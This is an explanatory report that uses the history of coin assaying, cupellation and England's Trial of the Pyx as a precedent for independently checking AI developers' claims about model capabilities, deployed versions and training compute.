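# Coin assaying as a precedent for verifying AI models' claimed capabilities and training compute

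## What a coin's stamp promised and what an AI developer claims

Coin assaying measures how much gold or silver a coin contains. For most of the medieval and early modern period, European money consisted largely of precious-metal coins, and a person who took one in payment usually had only the stamp to judge it by. An assay let someone other than the coiner check whether the metal matched the stamp.

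Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) are in something like the coiner's position. They sell the use of models whose inner workings customers cannot inspect, and they publish claims about how well those models perform, which version is on offer and how much computing went into training it. The history of coinage is a possible precedent for testing these claims. But historians of money and computer scientists have mostly worked separately, so the parallel has to be argued from the details of both coinage and AI.

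### The silver penny

A ruler who put his stamp on a silver penny vouched for its weight and its fineness, the share of precious metal in the alloy. Munro (2012), in *The Technology and Economics of Coinage Debasements*, explains that this let anyone count coins instead of weighing the metal and testing its purity, which was slow and error-prone. Historians describe coins counted at face value as passing "by tale".

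England's standard alloy was sterling silver. Munro gives the recipe for a 12-ounce pound as 11 ounces 2 pennyweight of silver and 18 pennyweight of copper. A pennyweight is a twentieth of an ounce, according to *the pennyweight*, an article from the LBMA, the London bullion market's trade association. The silver therefore makes up 222 (11 × 20 + 2) of the pound's 240 pennyweight. This is 92.5%, or 925 parts per thousand, which is what jewellers still mean by sterling.

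The crown fixed the coin's weight indirectly, by setting how many pennies the mint should make from a pound. *The Weight Standard of the English Coinage 1158-1279* (Allen, 2005) gives the figure for 1279 as 243 pennies from a Tower pound of 5,400 troy grains. That is about 22.2 grains, or 1.44 grams, per penny, of which 1.33 grams should have been silver. The penny was already slightly lighter than a true pennyweight of 22.5 grains, though nobody could have felt the difference by hand.

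No single penny matched the figure exactly. Mint workers cut blanks from thin sheets of alloyed silver, laid each blank on a lower die, struck it with an upper one and trimmed the flattened coin with shears. Munro points out that coins from one session differed in size, shape and weight, and that mint regulations allowed for this with a tolerance, which English mints called the remedy. So the promise held for a pound's worth of pennies, and one coin might be light without anyone having cheated.

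The mint master, who ran the mint under contract to the crown, had to keep the promise. In 1279 the master was William de Turnmire, whose indenture (a formal written agreement) set out the weight standard. Merchants brought silver to the mint and received coins, less a charge. Part of the charge covered the master's costs for copper, labour, tools and rent, and the rest went to the ruler as profit.

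### Who could cheat, and who could tell

The master had an obvious way to cheat. If he turned a thousand pounds of metal into 243,000 pennies and replaced a twentieth of the silver with copper, he would keep enough silver for 12,150 more good pennies, and each bad one would be short by less than 0.07 grams. Holders of coins could clip them, cutting metal from the edge and spending the coin at face value. Forgers struck imitations in poorer metal. The ruler, who guaranteed the coins, could order a debasement, which reduced the precious metal in a coin but kept its old name. Munro quotes the fourteenth-century French philosopher Nicholas Oresme, who thought princes claimed the power to alter the coinage mainly for profit.

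A ruler and a mint master could also both gain from poor coins. *Asymmetric information and commodity money* (Gandal and Sussman, 1997) describes how the French crown fined private mint masters whose coins fell below standard, yet measured fineness in a way that favoured the masters. The paper says this method encouraged masters to make poor coins, and the crown made money from the result.

Ordinary users could do little about any of this. Accurate scales were expensive for most tradesmen and shopkeepers, and because hammered coins varied in weight anyway, a user would have had to weigh a great many to tell a real shortfall from normal variation. Fineness was even harder to check. The quick test was to rub the coin on a touchstone and compare the streak with that of known metal. Most tradesmen did not own a touchstone, and Munro cites numismatists who thought touchstones could at best detect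 differences in fineness of five to ten percent. The dishonest master's penny, missing a twentieth of its silver, would have been at the limit of what they could detect. Testing small coins was also less worthwhile, because assaying them was no less trouble than assaying valuable ones.

The crown also did not publish enough for people to work out how much metal each coin contained. *Coin Reconsidered* (Desan, 2010), a legal scholar's history of early English money, notes that the public knew the mint price, the number of coins a merchant got back for a given weight of silver. But the crown did not publish the total number the mint struck from that silver. In an invented example, a merchant who hands over a pound of silver and gets 231 pennies back cannot tell whether the mint struck 243 and kept 12, or struck 250 lighter ones and kept 19. The crown discouraged the public from weighing coins,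 though its own accounting office, the Exchequer, demanded extra when taxpayers brought in coin of poor quality.

Many users may not have minded much if a coin was short of silver. Desan argues that a penny was worth more than its silver because the crown took it in taxes and the courts accepted it in settlement of debts. If that is right, a penny somewhat short of silver still did most of what its holder wanted, provided the next person counted it as a penny. Munro also finds that people in domestic trade almost always took silver coins by tale (by count rather than weight), and that those who marked coins down for missing metal were mainly merchants dealing in gold across borders. Free circulation is therefore weak evidence that a coin contained the metal it was supposed to.

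### What a trained model is

The AI models in this report are mostly language models, the kind behind chatbots. A language model takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next word. To write, the software picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats the computation.

The developer trains the program to make these predictions instead of writing rules for them by hand. Training starts with a very large set of adjustable numbers, which the program uses to predict the next word in many passages of existing text. After each batch of passages, the developer shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. The final numbers are called the model weights, a term unrelated to the weight of a coin. Anyone who has the model weights and the code to run them has the model.

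Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. Training the largest models takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros. Training compute matters to outsiders because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable, and because some laws, including the European Union's AI Act, use it to decide which developers have extra duties.

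Some developers publish their model weights. Others keep the weights on their own computers and let customers send in text and receive text back, either through a chat page or through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's program do this automatically. Such a model is sealed, meaning that outsiders can query it but cannot see its weights or training records. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, stress that the customer may not be dealing with a language model alone. The developer may have added hidden instructions, filters, a web search or a second model, and an outsider cannot tell what each part of the system contributed to the answer.

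People arguing about how to check such systems constantly bring up benchmarks and cryptographic hashes. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In a very simple one, a model might have to say whether each of a thousand numbers is prime, and its score would be the share of correct answers. A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one digit in the file gives, for all practical purposes, a different one. Designers of hash functions aim to make it infeasible to construct a second file with the same hash. If a developer publishes the hash of its model weights today, an inspector who gets hold of the file next year can check that it is the same file. The hash is comparable to a seal on a bag of coins rather than an assay, because it doesn't help the inspector judge whether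 the model is any good.

### Three claims, and two kinds of promise

The developer of a sealed model typically asks outsiders to believe its claims about what the model can do. The developer may report a benchmark score, or state that the model can complete a certain kind of programming job or cannot give a novice serious help with a weapon.

It also asks them to believe, often implicitly, that the model now answering customers is the one that earned the score. The model's name is not enough to confirm this, since Michaelov and colleagues found three dated versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o offered under that name. They also cite work on two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose performance on a test of recognising prime numbers varied by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. They suggest that providers could ease the problem by letting users specify an exact version, keeping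 old versions available for a reasonable period, and giving credible assurances that they are doing both. They knew of no provider that did all this.

The remaining claim is about how much compute went into training. The customer has even less evidence for checking this claim, because the training took place months earlier in data centres the developer owned or rented.

Some of these claims state a minimum and others a maximum. A coin's stamp promised at least a certain amount of silver. A shopkeeper who found extra silver in a penny had no reason to complain, although the mint did. Claims about a product's skill also state a minimum, so a developer, like a coiner, is tempted to deliver less than promised. Claims about safety and legal status often state a maximum, such as that the model has no more than a certain level of dangerous ability, or that its training compute stayed below a threshold.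 A dishonest developer would then want the quantity to look smaller than it is. One company can easily face both pressures at once, since it gains from a high score in programming and a low one in breaking into computers, and the two skills overlap a good deal.

A claim that a model can do something requires different evidence from a claim that it can't. If a sealed model does a task once under fair conditions, it can do that task. Michaelov and colleagues therefore treat an existence proof, a demonstration that some model can do a thing at all, as one of the few inferences that closed access supports without further conditions. Failure is much less informative, because the testers may have asked badly or the developer may have trained the model to refuse, and someone who asks differently might still find the ability. Coins never posed this difficulty in the same form. An assayer who melts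 a coin recovers nearly all of its silver, so a single measurement establishes both the minimum and the maximum it could have contained.

### What has to hold for a test to replace trust

Assaying was useful because it let people rely on a measurement instead of on the coiner. For this to work, with coins or anything else, six conditions must hold.

1. The promised property lies in the object. A penny's silver is in the penny, and would be there if every mint record burned. A model's abilities presumably lie in its model weights and the software around them. Training compute is a fact about the past, and it is an open matter how much of that past a finished model preserves.

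2. Testing does not change the object. Melting a coin plainly does, which is tolerable only if the coins left over are like the one that went into the furnace. Asking a model a question leaves its model weights as they were, but it also shows the developer what the testers ask.

3. There is an agreed reference. Buyer, mint and assayer must mean the same thing by a pound and by sterling. FLOP at least gives compute a unit. For "dangerous ability" somebody would have to settle what the standard is before anyone could measure against it.

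4. A sample can stand for the whole. Nobody can assay every penny, and nobody can put every possible question to a model. The tester needs some reason to think that the untested remainder resembles the part that went through the test.

5. Later changes leave marks. A good result in January is worth little in June if someone can alter the object in between without its showing. For a sealed model the difficulty is that the person who most needs to see the marks has only the answers to look at.

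6. The examiner is independent. It is not enough that a test exists and that somebody pays fines under it. The French crown had both, and by Gandal and Sussman's account it profited from the bad coins. Whoever examines an AI developer's claims needs access that only the developer can readily give, and the terms of that access bear on how independent the examiner can be.

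## How assayers measured the precious metal in a coin

The amount of silver in a coin is the coin's weight multiplied by its fineness, so an assayer had to measure both. Weighing required only a balance and standard weights, but it can't detect debased metal. A penny in which copper has replaced a twentieth of the silver weighs the same as a good one if the mint cuts it to the right weight. The other tests all measure fineness, and the more reliable ones generally do more damage to the coin.

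### Weighing in water

The density test does not damage the coin. *The first hundred years of archaeometallurgical chemistry* (Pollard, 2016) retells the Roman writer Vitruvius's story of its discovery. King Hiero of Syracuse gave a goldsmith a weighed amount of gold to make a crown, and someone accused the smith of keeping some of the gold and replacing it with an equal weight of silver. Archimedes, in the third century BC, had to find out whether this was true without melting the crown. He noticed in the bath that his body displaced more water the further he sank, and realized he could measure the crown's volume the same way.

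The test works because every pure metal has a fixed density. A cubic centimetre of gold weighs 19.3 grams and one of silver 10.49 grams. A one-kilogram crown of pure gold therefore displaces 51.8 cubic centimetres of water. If a smith replaced 300 grams of the gold with an equal weight of silver, the crown would still weigh a kilogram but would displace 64.9 cubic centimetres (700 ÷ 19.3 + 300 ÷ 10.49).

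In practice the tester weighs the object twice, once in air and once hanging in water. The difference is the weight of the displaced water, so:

density = weight in air ÷ (weight in air − weight in water)

A single density measurement can determine only one unknown, so the tester has to know which metals are in the alloy. An alloy with a density of 15 is about 66% gold if the rest is silver, but about 75% gold if the rest is copper.

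The test also works better for crowns than for pennies. Replacing a twentieth of the silver in a 1.44-gram sterling penny with the same weight of copper increases its volume by about one cubic millimetre, enough to displace one more milligram of water. An air bubble just over a millimetre across, clinging to a good penny, would make it appear equally debased.

In 1992, Mercer tried the density test on ten gold alloys of known composition and, in *Methods for Determining Gold Content of Jewelry Metals*, judged it the least suitable of four methods. For eight of the alloys, it indicated less gold than they contained. For one 14-carat alloy (583 parts gold per thousand), she expected a density of about 14.9 and measured 13.0. But her expected figure seems to be wrong, because she multiplied each metal's share of the weight by its density and added the results. Adding the metals' volumes instead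 gives a density of about 13.0 for an alloy of 583 parts gold and 417 parts copper, which matches her measurement. The test was probably better than she concluded, though her practical complaints about bubbles and stray water droplets still hold.

### The touchstone

The tester rubs a gold coin on a touchstone, a piece of dark, fine-grained stone such as basalt. This removes only a smear of metal, which forms a streak on the stone. The tester compares the streak with those left by touch needles, which are strips of gold alloy of known fineness. Silver and copper change the colour of gold, so the needle with the most similar streak indicates the coin's fineness. From the fourteenth century, testers also drew a drop of acid across all the streaks. Acid attacks copper and silver much faster than gold, so a streak of poorer metal discolours sooner.

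Claims about the touchstone's accuracy vary widely. The oldest comes from the Greek philosopher Theophrastus, who wrote around 315 BC. Pollard cites a modern calculation from Theophrastus's text which implies that a tester could detect one part of impurity in 144, or 7 parts per thousand, and adds that, if true, nobody surpassed this until modern times. Mercer's article gives a modern figure of 10 to 20 parts per thousand, or 5 for an experienced tester with finely graduated needles. An undated trade guide, 911Metallurgist's *Touchstone Gold Tester*, gives a margin of one carat, which is a twenty-fourth, or 42 parts per thousand. The numismatists Munro cites put the margin at 50 to 100 parts per thousand. Much of the variation presumably comes from the needles and the tester's eye, and an ordinary medieval shopkeeper would have been among the less accurate testers.

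All the better figures are for gold. Most English money, however, was silver, and according to the Historical Metallurgy Society's *Precious metal refining*, the only effective way to determine silver's purity was a fire assay. This is mostly because sterling and an alloy with a twentieth less silver are both white, and their streaks on a touchstone look much alike.

Even for gold, professionals treat the touchstone as a preliminary test. *The Hallmarking Process*, by the Goldsmiths' Company Assay Office in London, explains that staff use a touch test to check that the articles in a packet are alike and to get a first indication of their fineness before a proper assay.

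### Cupellation

The proper assay for silver coin was cupellation, which separates the silver from the copper so that the assayer can weigh it. Pollard writes that by the twelfth century it was an essential part of the English mint's work. The assayer melts a small sample of the coin with lead in a cupel, a shallow cup of compressed ash about three centimetres across. The lead and copper soak into the cup, leaving a bead of silver.

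The fullest modern account is Lohne, Ulseth and Risvaag's *The Mint in the Nidaros Archbishop's Palace* (2021). They studied 186 cupels and fragments, most from the early sixteenth century, from the mint of the archbishops of Nidaros, now Trondheim in Norway. They then made their own cupels, following a recipe from a 1574 treatise by the German assayer Lazarus Ercker. They boiled two calves' heads, burned the skulls to ash, ground and washed the ash, moistened it with strong ale and hammered it into a mould. They added a layer of finer ash on top to help the silver gather into one bead.

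Assayers tested an alloy of 925 parts silver per thousand by wrapping a piece of it in about nine times its weight of lead and putting it in a cupel heated to 900 °C.

1. The lead melts at 327 °C and the coin metal dissolves in it.

2. Oxygen from the air turns the lead at the surface into lead oxide, or litharge, which melts at 888 °C. Litharge also oxidises the copper and carries the copper oxide away with it. Silver reacts with neither oxygen nor litharge.

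3. The molten litharge spreads into the pores of the ash, much as water spreads into a sponge. Molten metal does not wet the ash, and its surface tension keeps it together in a drop on top.

4. As the lead goes, the drop shrinks and grows richer in silver. At about 90% silver, solid crystals begin to form in it.

5. The last film of litharge breaks and the bright silver surface suddenly shows. Assayers call this the flash.

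6. The assayer cools the bead, brushes it clean and weighs it. The weight of the bead divided by the weight of the sample is the fineness.

Martinón-Torres, Thomas and colleagues explain in *Some problems and potentials of the study of cupellation remains* that bone ash suits the job because it absorbs the oxides without reacting with them. They also explain that with too little lead, some of the copper forms an oxide of its own, which dissolves silver and carries it into the cupel. To prevent this, there should be at least 16 times as much lead as copper by weight. A gram of sterling contains 0.075 grams of copper and needs only 1.2 grams of lead, but the coins of the Nidaros mint were about 70% copper, so a gram of them needed more than 11 grams. Adding far too much lead makes the assay take longer, and more silver escapes in fumes or into the cupel.

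The assayer can also go wrong by stopping too early. Ercker advised lifting out the cupel as soon as the bead had clearly flashed. When Lohne and colleagues cut open a bead cooled soon after the flash, they found lead and litharge trapped between the silver crystals, and estimated that the bead was only about 70% silver. Anyone who weighed it as pure would have overestimated the silver. An assayer testing sterling should have noticed the error, because the bead would have outweighed the original sample, but with a poor alloy it could have gone unnoticed.

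An assay can also fail if the bead cools too fast. Molten silver holds about fifty times as much oxygen as solid silver, so it releases oxygen as it freezes. If the outside of the bead freezes first, the trapped gas bursts through it and can throw out metal. Assayers call this spitting, and under the modern standard they must repeat the assay when it happens.

The furnace made all this harder. For *Fire Management in Practice*, Oakley (2025) built four charcoal-fired assay furnaces using designs from the sixteenth and nineteenth centuries. One could not get hot enough until he lengthened the chimney. In the early versions, the chamber holding the cupels was slow to reheat after he opened it. Ercker admitted that he could not properly describe how to regulate the fire, and that only long practice would teach it.

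### Correcting for lost silver

Even a well-run assay loses some silver into the cupel and the fumes. It can also gain some from the lead, because lead ores usually contain silver and old refiners did not remove all of it. Ercker knew that an assayer had to allow for both.

The second effect can be large. Lohne and colleagues used lead that was about 0.5% silver. In their first test they put 1.40 grams of it with 0.15 grams of alloy, so the lead added about 7 milligrams of silver. That is nearly 50 parts per thousand of the sample, as much as a mint master would gain by leaving out a twentieth of the silver.

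Ercker's safeguard was to assay the same metal twice and accept the result if the two beads weighed the same. This catches a mistake made with one sample, but not an error that affects both. For example, if the same silver-bearing lead is used in both assays, it adds silver to each bead, so the beads can match even though the result is too high.

A check sample shows how much metal is lost or gained during the assay. The assayer makes up a piece of metal of known fineness, as similar to the coin as possible, and puts it through the same furnace with the same lead. The coin has presumably lost or gained as much as the check. 911Metallurgist's *Estimate Silver in Coinage*, a set of laboratory instructions on a mining supplier's website, uses six cupels. Four hold samples of the coin, and the second and fifth hold checks, each made of 925 parts silver of known purity and 75 parts copper. Putting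 the checks among the coin samples makes sense because one part of a furnace may be hotter than another.

Suppose an assayer takes 1,000 milligrams of metal from some melted pennies and gets a bead of 902 milligrams. Without correction, the fineness is 902, which is 23 parts per thousand below sterling. But the check, which began with 925 milligrams of silver, gave a bead of 915, so the process lost 10 milligrams. Adding those back gives the pennies a fineness of 912, which is 13 parts below sterling. Without the check, the assayer would have held the mint master responsible for nearly twice the real shortfall. If the lead had added 2 milligrams of silver to each cupel, both beads would have been 2 milligrams heavier and the corrected fineness would have been the same.

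The accuracy of the correction depends on the check metal. 911Metallurgist's *Weighing Gold for Assay Checks & Proofs* points out that a gold assay gives a coin's fineness relative to the metal assayed beside it, and that it is doubtful whether anyone has ever prepared absolutely pure gold for the purpose. The English mint compared its coins with official trial plates, so an error in a plate would have carried over into every result based on it.

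### How accurate the old assays were

The Goldsmiths' Company Assay Office uses cupellation for gold and gives its accuracy as about 1 part per thousand. It no longer uses cupellation for silver. Instead, its staff dissolve the sample in nitric acid and add measured amounts of salt solution until all the silver has turned into solid silver chloride. They calculate the amount of silver from the amount of salt used, also to about 1 part per thousand, and no silver is lost to a cupel. British coin testers had switched to wet chemistry by 1928, when Rose's *How Coins Are Tested* described assayers judging the last decimal place by eye from a faint cloud in a clear liquid.

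Sixteenth-century assayers were less accurate, but it is hard to say by how much. The first replica assay by Lohne and colleagues gave 930 parts per thousand for an alloy of 925. This is weak evidence of the method's accuracy, because their balance was too coarse for such a small bead and the silver in the lead could have shifted the result by far more than 5 parts. A later assay, with half an hour in the furnace and slow cooling, gave 915, which they reduced to 889 after allowing for litharge stuck to the bead and impurities inside it. They conclude that a careful assay by the old method was accurate to within 1 to 3%, or 10 to 30 parts per thousand, and that a master who raised the heat correctly at the end could have done better. This estimate comes from modern researchers who were still learning the method.

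At least one assay result survives from the Nidaros mint. In 1532 King Christian II had the mint's moneyer, Jacob Schult, assay the silver mountings of St Halvard's shrine, possibly because he needed silver to pay his soldiers. Schult reported 15 lots and 6 grains to the mark. With 18 grains to the lot and 16 lots to the mark, that is 276 parts in 288, or 958 per thousand. One grain is about 3.5 parts per thousand, a much finer precision than the replicas could justify. Schult may have been that precise, but nobody can now check, and the units in his report show only the precision he claimed.

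Even at the cautious estimate of its accuracy, an assay could have caught a serious fraud. A mint master who left out a twentieth of the silver would have produced coins of about 879 parts per thousand, which is 46 below sterling and outside the error of a careful assay. One who left out a two-hundredth would have been safe from any single test, unless the assayer was much more accurate than the replicas suggest.

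Archaeologists can also assess old assayers' work from their discarded cups, or cupels, which retain the lead, the copper and any silver lost in the assay. Excavations at the mint in Porto, Portugal, produced 171 cupels. Hsu and Martinón-Torres (2019), in *Fire assay and cupellation at the late medieval Porto Mint, Portugal*, analysed examples from two separate parts of the site, dating from the fourteenth to the sixteenth century. They argue that assayers probably used one set to test bulk metal as it entered the mint and the other to test the quality of coins. If so, the mint checked both the metal merchants brought in and the coins its own workers made, though the cupels can't show what happened when a batch failed.

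Most of the Porto cupels were a mixture of bone ash and wood ash, although treatise writers considered bone ash best. The mixture may have been a sensible choice, because Hsu (2023), in *Fire Assay, Cupellation and the Dissemination of Technical Knowledge in Post-Medieval Europe*, found in her own experiments that inexpert users had trouble getting reproducible results from bone-ash cupels they had made themselves. She also found that the Porto assayers kept the two ashes in similar proportions. She concludes from the silver left in cupels from several European sites that mints used more standardised methods than other workshops did.

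Even a cupel made to a good recipe could absorb silver and make the assay inaccurate. Cupels from the Tower of London, which probably belonged to the Tudor mint, were pure bone ash with a fine facing, as the treatises recommended. Yet White (2010), in *Legge's Mount, the Tower of London, London*, found that silver made up as much as 1% of the material in parts of one used cupel. That is high for the period, and because a cupel weighs many times more than the sample, even a low concentration can be a serious loss. The cupel contained enough lead, so White suspects that silver seeped in through cracks that opened as the cup dried. By contrast, Rehren, in *Alchemy and Fire Assay*, found extremely little silver in a sixteenth-century bone-ash cupel from Cologne.

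### Separating gold from silver

Gold and silver both survive cupellation and end up in the same bead. When Lohne and colleagues cupelled an alloy with 585 parts gold and 198 parts silver, the bead came to 778 parts, close to their sum of 783. An assayer could not have told from the bead's weight how much of it was gold, so a coiner who replaced gold with silver would pass a test that stopped at cupellation.

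The next step is parting, in which nitric acid dissolves the silver and leaves the gold. European assayers adopted this method in the late Middle Ages, once they had learned to make mineral acids. Flasks for distilling nitric acid were found beside the Tower of London cupels.

The assayer begins by adding silver, because in a bead that is mostly gold, the gold keeps the acid from reaching the silver. Sheffield Assay Office's *From the Bible to State of the Art* (2019) puts the right amount of added silver at two to three times the expected weight of gold, which makes gold roughly a quarter of the mixture. The silver then forms a continuous network that the acid can dissolve all the way through.

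Parting had changed little by 1866, when Field described in *The Trial of the Pyx* how he did it as assay master of the Royal Mint. He wrapped the gold and the added silver in lead and cupelled them. He hammered the bead flat, rolled it to the thickness of a card, heated it to soften it and curled it into a loose roll called a cornet. He boiled the cornet in nitric acid, then in stronger acid, washed it twice in distilled water and heated it until it was bright. He then weighed the gold that remained.

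Suppose a 500-milligram sample of a coin is assayed with 1,150 milligrams of added pure silver, and the final cornet weighs 455 milligrams. The fineness is 910, just under the 917 of 22-carat gold. The added silver doesn't affect the calculation because the acid has dissolved it all. If any silver remains, it is counted as gold and the measured fineness is too high, so assayers run a check here too. Field treated pieces of the trial plate in the same way as the coins and reported how far the coins were above or below it. Sheffield includes at least two samples of 99.99% pure gold in every batch.

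### Coins with a better surface than core

A touchstone streak comes only from the surface of a coin, and a dishonest maker can make the surface finer than the rest. The simplest way is to cover a copper core with silver. If the silver is 0.02 mm thick on each face of a coin 1 mm thick, it makes up only 4% of the coin's volume, but a light rub on the stone picks up only silver.

Users can catch a plated coin by cutting into it. A density test may also reveal a copper core under silver plating, since copper is about 15% less dense than silver, but a forger who knows this can use a heavier core. Mercer notes that the test can miss gold plating over lead. It may also miss silver plating over lead, which is only a little denser than silver.

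A mint could get a similar effect without plating. Heating a blank of silver and copper in air oxidises the copper near the surface, and a mild acid then dissolves the oxide, leaving a surface of nearly pure silver. Mints used this process, called blanching, to give coins of the proper standard a clean finish, but it disguised debased metal just as well. During the Great Debasement, in the last years of Henry VIII, English testoons (shillings) fell to one-third silver but still looked white when they left the mint. With use, the silver surface wore off the highest point of the design, the nose on the king's full-face portrait, and the copper showed through. People called him "Old Coppernose". They could now see the debasement without an assayer, but only after the coins had circulated for some time.

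The surface of a gold coin could also make it look finer than it was. Craddock, Cowell and Guerra (2023), in *The assay and refining of gold in the post-medieval Islamic world*, cite a thirteenth-century treatise for the Cairo mint with instructions for treating gold blanks to improve their surfaces before striking.

Modern scientists have run into the same problem. In X-ray fluorescence, an instrument fires X-rays at a coin and identifies the metals from the X-rays that come back. The method is quick and leaves no mark, but the returning rays come only from a thin layer near the surface. Roman silver coins often have more silver at the surface than beneath it, partly because of how the mint made them and partly because copper leaches out over centuries in the ground. Scholars who X-rayed these coins without removing the surface layer overestimated their silver, sometimes badly, and samples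 later drilled from the interior gave lower figures. To avoid this error when analysing Moroccan gold from a seventeenth-century shipwreck, Craddock and colleagues rubbed a spot of about two square millimetres on each coin with abrasive paper until they reached the metal underneath.

Chemists who analysed ancient bronzes in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries dissolved as much as a gram of metal at a time, which no museum would now allow. Pollard argues that surface enrichment could therefore have affected their results only slightly, so in this respect their figures may be more reliable than some made with much better instruments.

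Melting avoids this problem because it mixes the skin with the core, so the bead contains the silver from the whole piece, whatever the coiner did to the surface. But melting destroys the piece tested. The smallest piece that Lohne and colleagues used weighed 0.15 grams, about a tenth of an English penny, and cutting that much off a penny spoils it. A mint could therefore assay only a sample of its coins.

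### Why the coiner's word does not matter

Someone who relies on a cupellation has to trust the assayer, the balance and the check metal, but not the coiner. Silver is an element, so neither the coiner nor the assay furnace can create or destroy it. Any silver missing from the bead has gone into the cupel or the air, and the assayer can estimate that loss from the check sample.

A coin contains the same amount of silver whether or not it is being tested. To pass the assay, a coiner therefore has to put the silver in, keep the bad coins away from the assayer or corrupt the assayer. Knowing exactly how cupellation works doesn't help, but a coiner who knows that the touchstone tests metal from the surface can blanch the coin to make its surface richer in silver.

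If anyone doubts the result, a second assayer can test another piece of the same ingot and should get the same answer, within the method's error. In a modern example, the Massachusetts firm that made Mercer's ten gold alloys measured their composition, partly by fire assay. Goldsmiths' Hall in London then assayed the metal independently and confirmed the firm's results.

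## How the Trial of the Pyx judged a mint's output from a sample

A mint could assay only a sample of its coins, so the result was useful only if the sample resembled the rest. England addressed this with the Trial of the Pyx, a public examination of coins that the mint had set aside in a locked box, the pyx, as it worked. The Royal Mint Museum dates these checks to at least 1282, while Stigler's lecture *Statistics and the Question of Standards* (1996) puts their beginning as early as 1150. The trial still takes place every year.

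### Filling the box

An ordinance of 1279 required the master of the mint to put aside one coin for every ten pounds of silver he minted. At 243 pennies to the pound, that is one penny in 2,430. The coins went into a box with two keys. The master kept one, and the warden, the crown's officer at the mint, kept the other. Four times a year the king's assayer took the box to the Exchequer, where officials compared its contents with a standard coin kept there.

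The timing of the sampling mattered as much as the lock. The coins in the box came from ordinary days' work. If the Exchequer had instead asked for samples on the day of the trial, the master could have struck a special batch of good pennies the night before. Once a coin was in the box, he could not swap it without the warden's help. The arrangement also protected the master, because the warden couldn't slip in bad coins to ruin him. An AI developer that prepares a special copy of its model for evaluators is like a master who strikes his samples after hearing the date of the trial.

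The ordinance was weaker on how to choose the coin. The master set it aside himself, and if he could pick freely, he needed only one good penny in every 2,430 to pass. A description from 1280, which Stigler quotes, shows that people had thought about this problem. The master and the changer, an official who exchanged money for the public, mixed a heap of coins by hand on a table. The changer then took handfuls from the middle, moving round the heap nine or ten times, until he had six pounds, or nearly 1,500 pennies. It is unclear whether the heap came out of the box or was new coin waiting to leave the mint. Stigler argues that parties so suspicious of each other would have accepted only a draw that looked random to them. He is probably right, but this is an inference, because the earliest documents do not describe the draw.

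By 1866 the mint had a much more elaborate routine, which Field also described. Gold coins arrived in 15-pound bags called journeys. From each of 100 bags, officials counted out a pound of coins, weighed it and removed two pieces. One was assayed before the money left the mint. The other pieces, 100 in all, went into paper packets, which the master, the deputy master and the assay master sealed with their private seals and locked in an iron chest. About one in 700 sovereigns, the standard gold coin of the time, went into the chest.

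The chest had three locks, and the same three officers held the keys. Because all three men worked at the mint, this was not necessarily safer than a box with two keys. In 1279, someone whose job was to watch the master had held one of the keys.

### Weighing and melting

A memorandum from Queen Anne's reign, published by The Newton Project, lists the steps of a trial. The mint's officers opened the box and poured the gold and silver onto a table. The Lord Treasurer had the standard weights and the trial plates (pieces of metal of official fineness) brought from the Treasury. The Lord Chancellor then asked a jury to try the coins "by fire, by water, by touch or by weight", or by any combination. In practice the jury relied on weight and fire.

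The jury weighed the coins together, perhaps a hundred at a time. Stigler admires this as experimental design, because every use of a balance introduces a small error, and weighing a hundred coins separately and adding up the results would introduce a hundred such errors instead of one. It also melted some of the coins into a single ingot and assayed pieces of it beside the trial plates.

Both steps measure an average. If half of a mint's coins were 5% too heavy and the other half 5% too light, the pile would weigh exactly what it should. But merchants would pick out the heavy coins, melt them and have them recoined at a profit, leaving everyone else with the light ones. A debased batch could also go undetected in the ingot if other batches contained extra silver. The modern jury partly addresses this problem by weighing some coins individually as well as in bulk, according to the Royal Mint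 Museum. The mint Field described partly addressed it by assaying coins before release.

Finally, the jury compared its results with the deviation the mint was allowed, called the remedy, and gave a verdict. By then most of the coins were in circulation and hard to recall. The trial could hold the mint's master to account for the past year's work and make him more careful the next year, but it could not protect people who had already accepted his coins.

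### The trial of 29 August 1716

Almost all the figures from one trial survive. The mint's master was the physicist Isaac Newton, who ran it for the last decades of his life. Newton and the Mint's *Result of pyx trial held 29 August 1716*, transcribed on an Oxford University website, covers coins struck since 2 August 1715. In that time the mint had turned 34,610 pounds of gold into coins with a face value of £1,540,145.

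The pyx held 2,306 gold coins: 2,292 guineas, 12 half guineas and two five-pound pieces. At the record's rate of 20 shillings to the guinea, their face value was £2,308. The sample works out to about one guinea for every 15 pounds of gold, so the mint was probably already sampling once per journey.

The weights were checked before the coins were weighed. The Exchequer and Goldsmiths' Hall each had a standard set weighing 512 ounces, and the Goldsmiths' set was 18 grains heavier, a difference of about 7 parts in 100,000.

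The mint now used the troy pound of 12 ounces, or 5,760 grains, with 24 grains to the pennyweight. Newton's contract required him to make £44 10s of gold coin from each pound. The coins in the pyx weighed 51 pounds 8 ounces 12 pennyweight 6 grains, or 51.718 pounds, so at the standard rate they were worth:

51.718 × £44.5 = £2,301.44, or £2,301 8s 9d

The face value was £6 11s 3d more than this, so the coins were too light.

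The contract allowed a remedy of 40 grains on the pound, "either in fineness or weight or both". On 51.718 pounds this comes to about 2,068 grains of gold, worth £15 19s 6d. Whoever did the calculation then halved this allowance. The reason isn't recorded, but the other half was presumably for any shortfall in fineness.

| | In money | In grains of gold |
|---|---|---|
| Face value, and the weight it required | £2,308 | 298,743 |
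| What the coins weighed | £2,301 8s 9d | 297,894 |
| Shortfall | £6 11s 3d | 849 |
| Whole remedy | £15 19s 6d | 2,068 |
| Half, applied to weight | £7 19s 9d | 1,034 |
| Left to spare | £1 8s 6d | 185 |

The gold coins therefore passed on weight, having used up about four-fifths of the halved allowance.

For the assay, the jury took out 44 coins with a face value of £44 10s, which should have weighed exactly a pound but were 21 grains short. This was within the full remedy of 40 grains on one pound. It was one grain more than the halved allowance, but nobody judged these coins alone by that limit. Melting them lost another 8 grains. The jury then assayed the metal against a trial plate made in 1688 and reported it as "Standard", without giving a figure.

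This result was better than that of the 1710 trial, when the jury found the gold coins deficient but within the remedy. Newton, in *Of the assaying of Gold and Silver*, blamed the deficiency on a trial plate that was finer than the standard.

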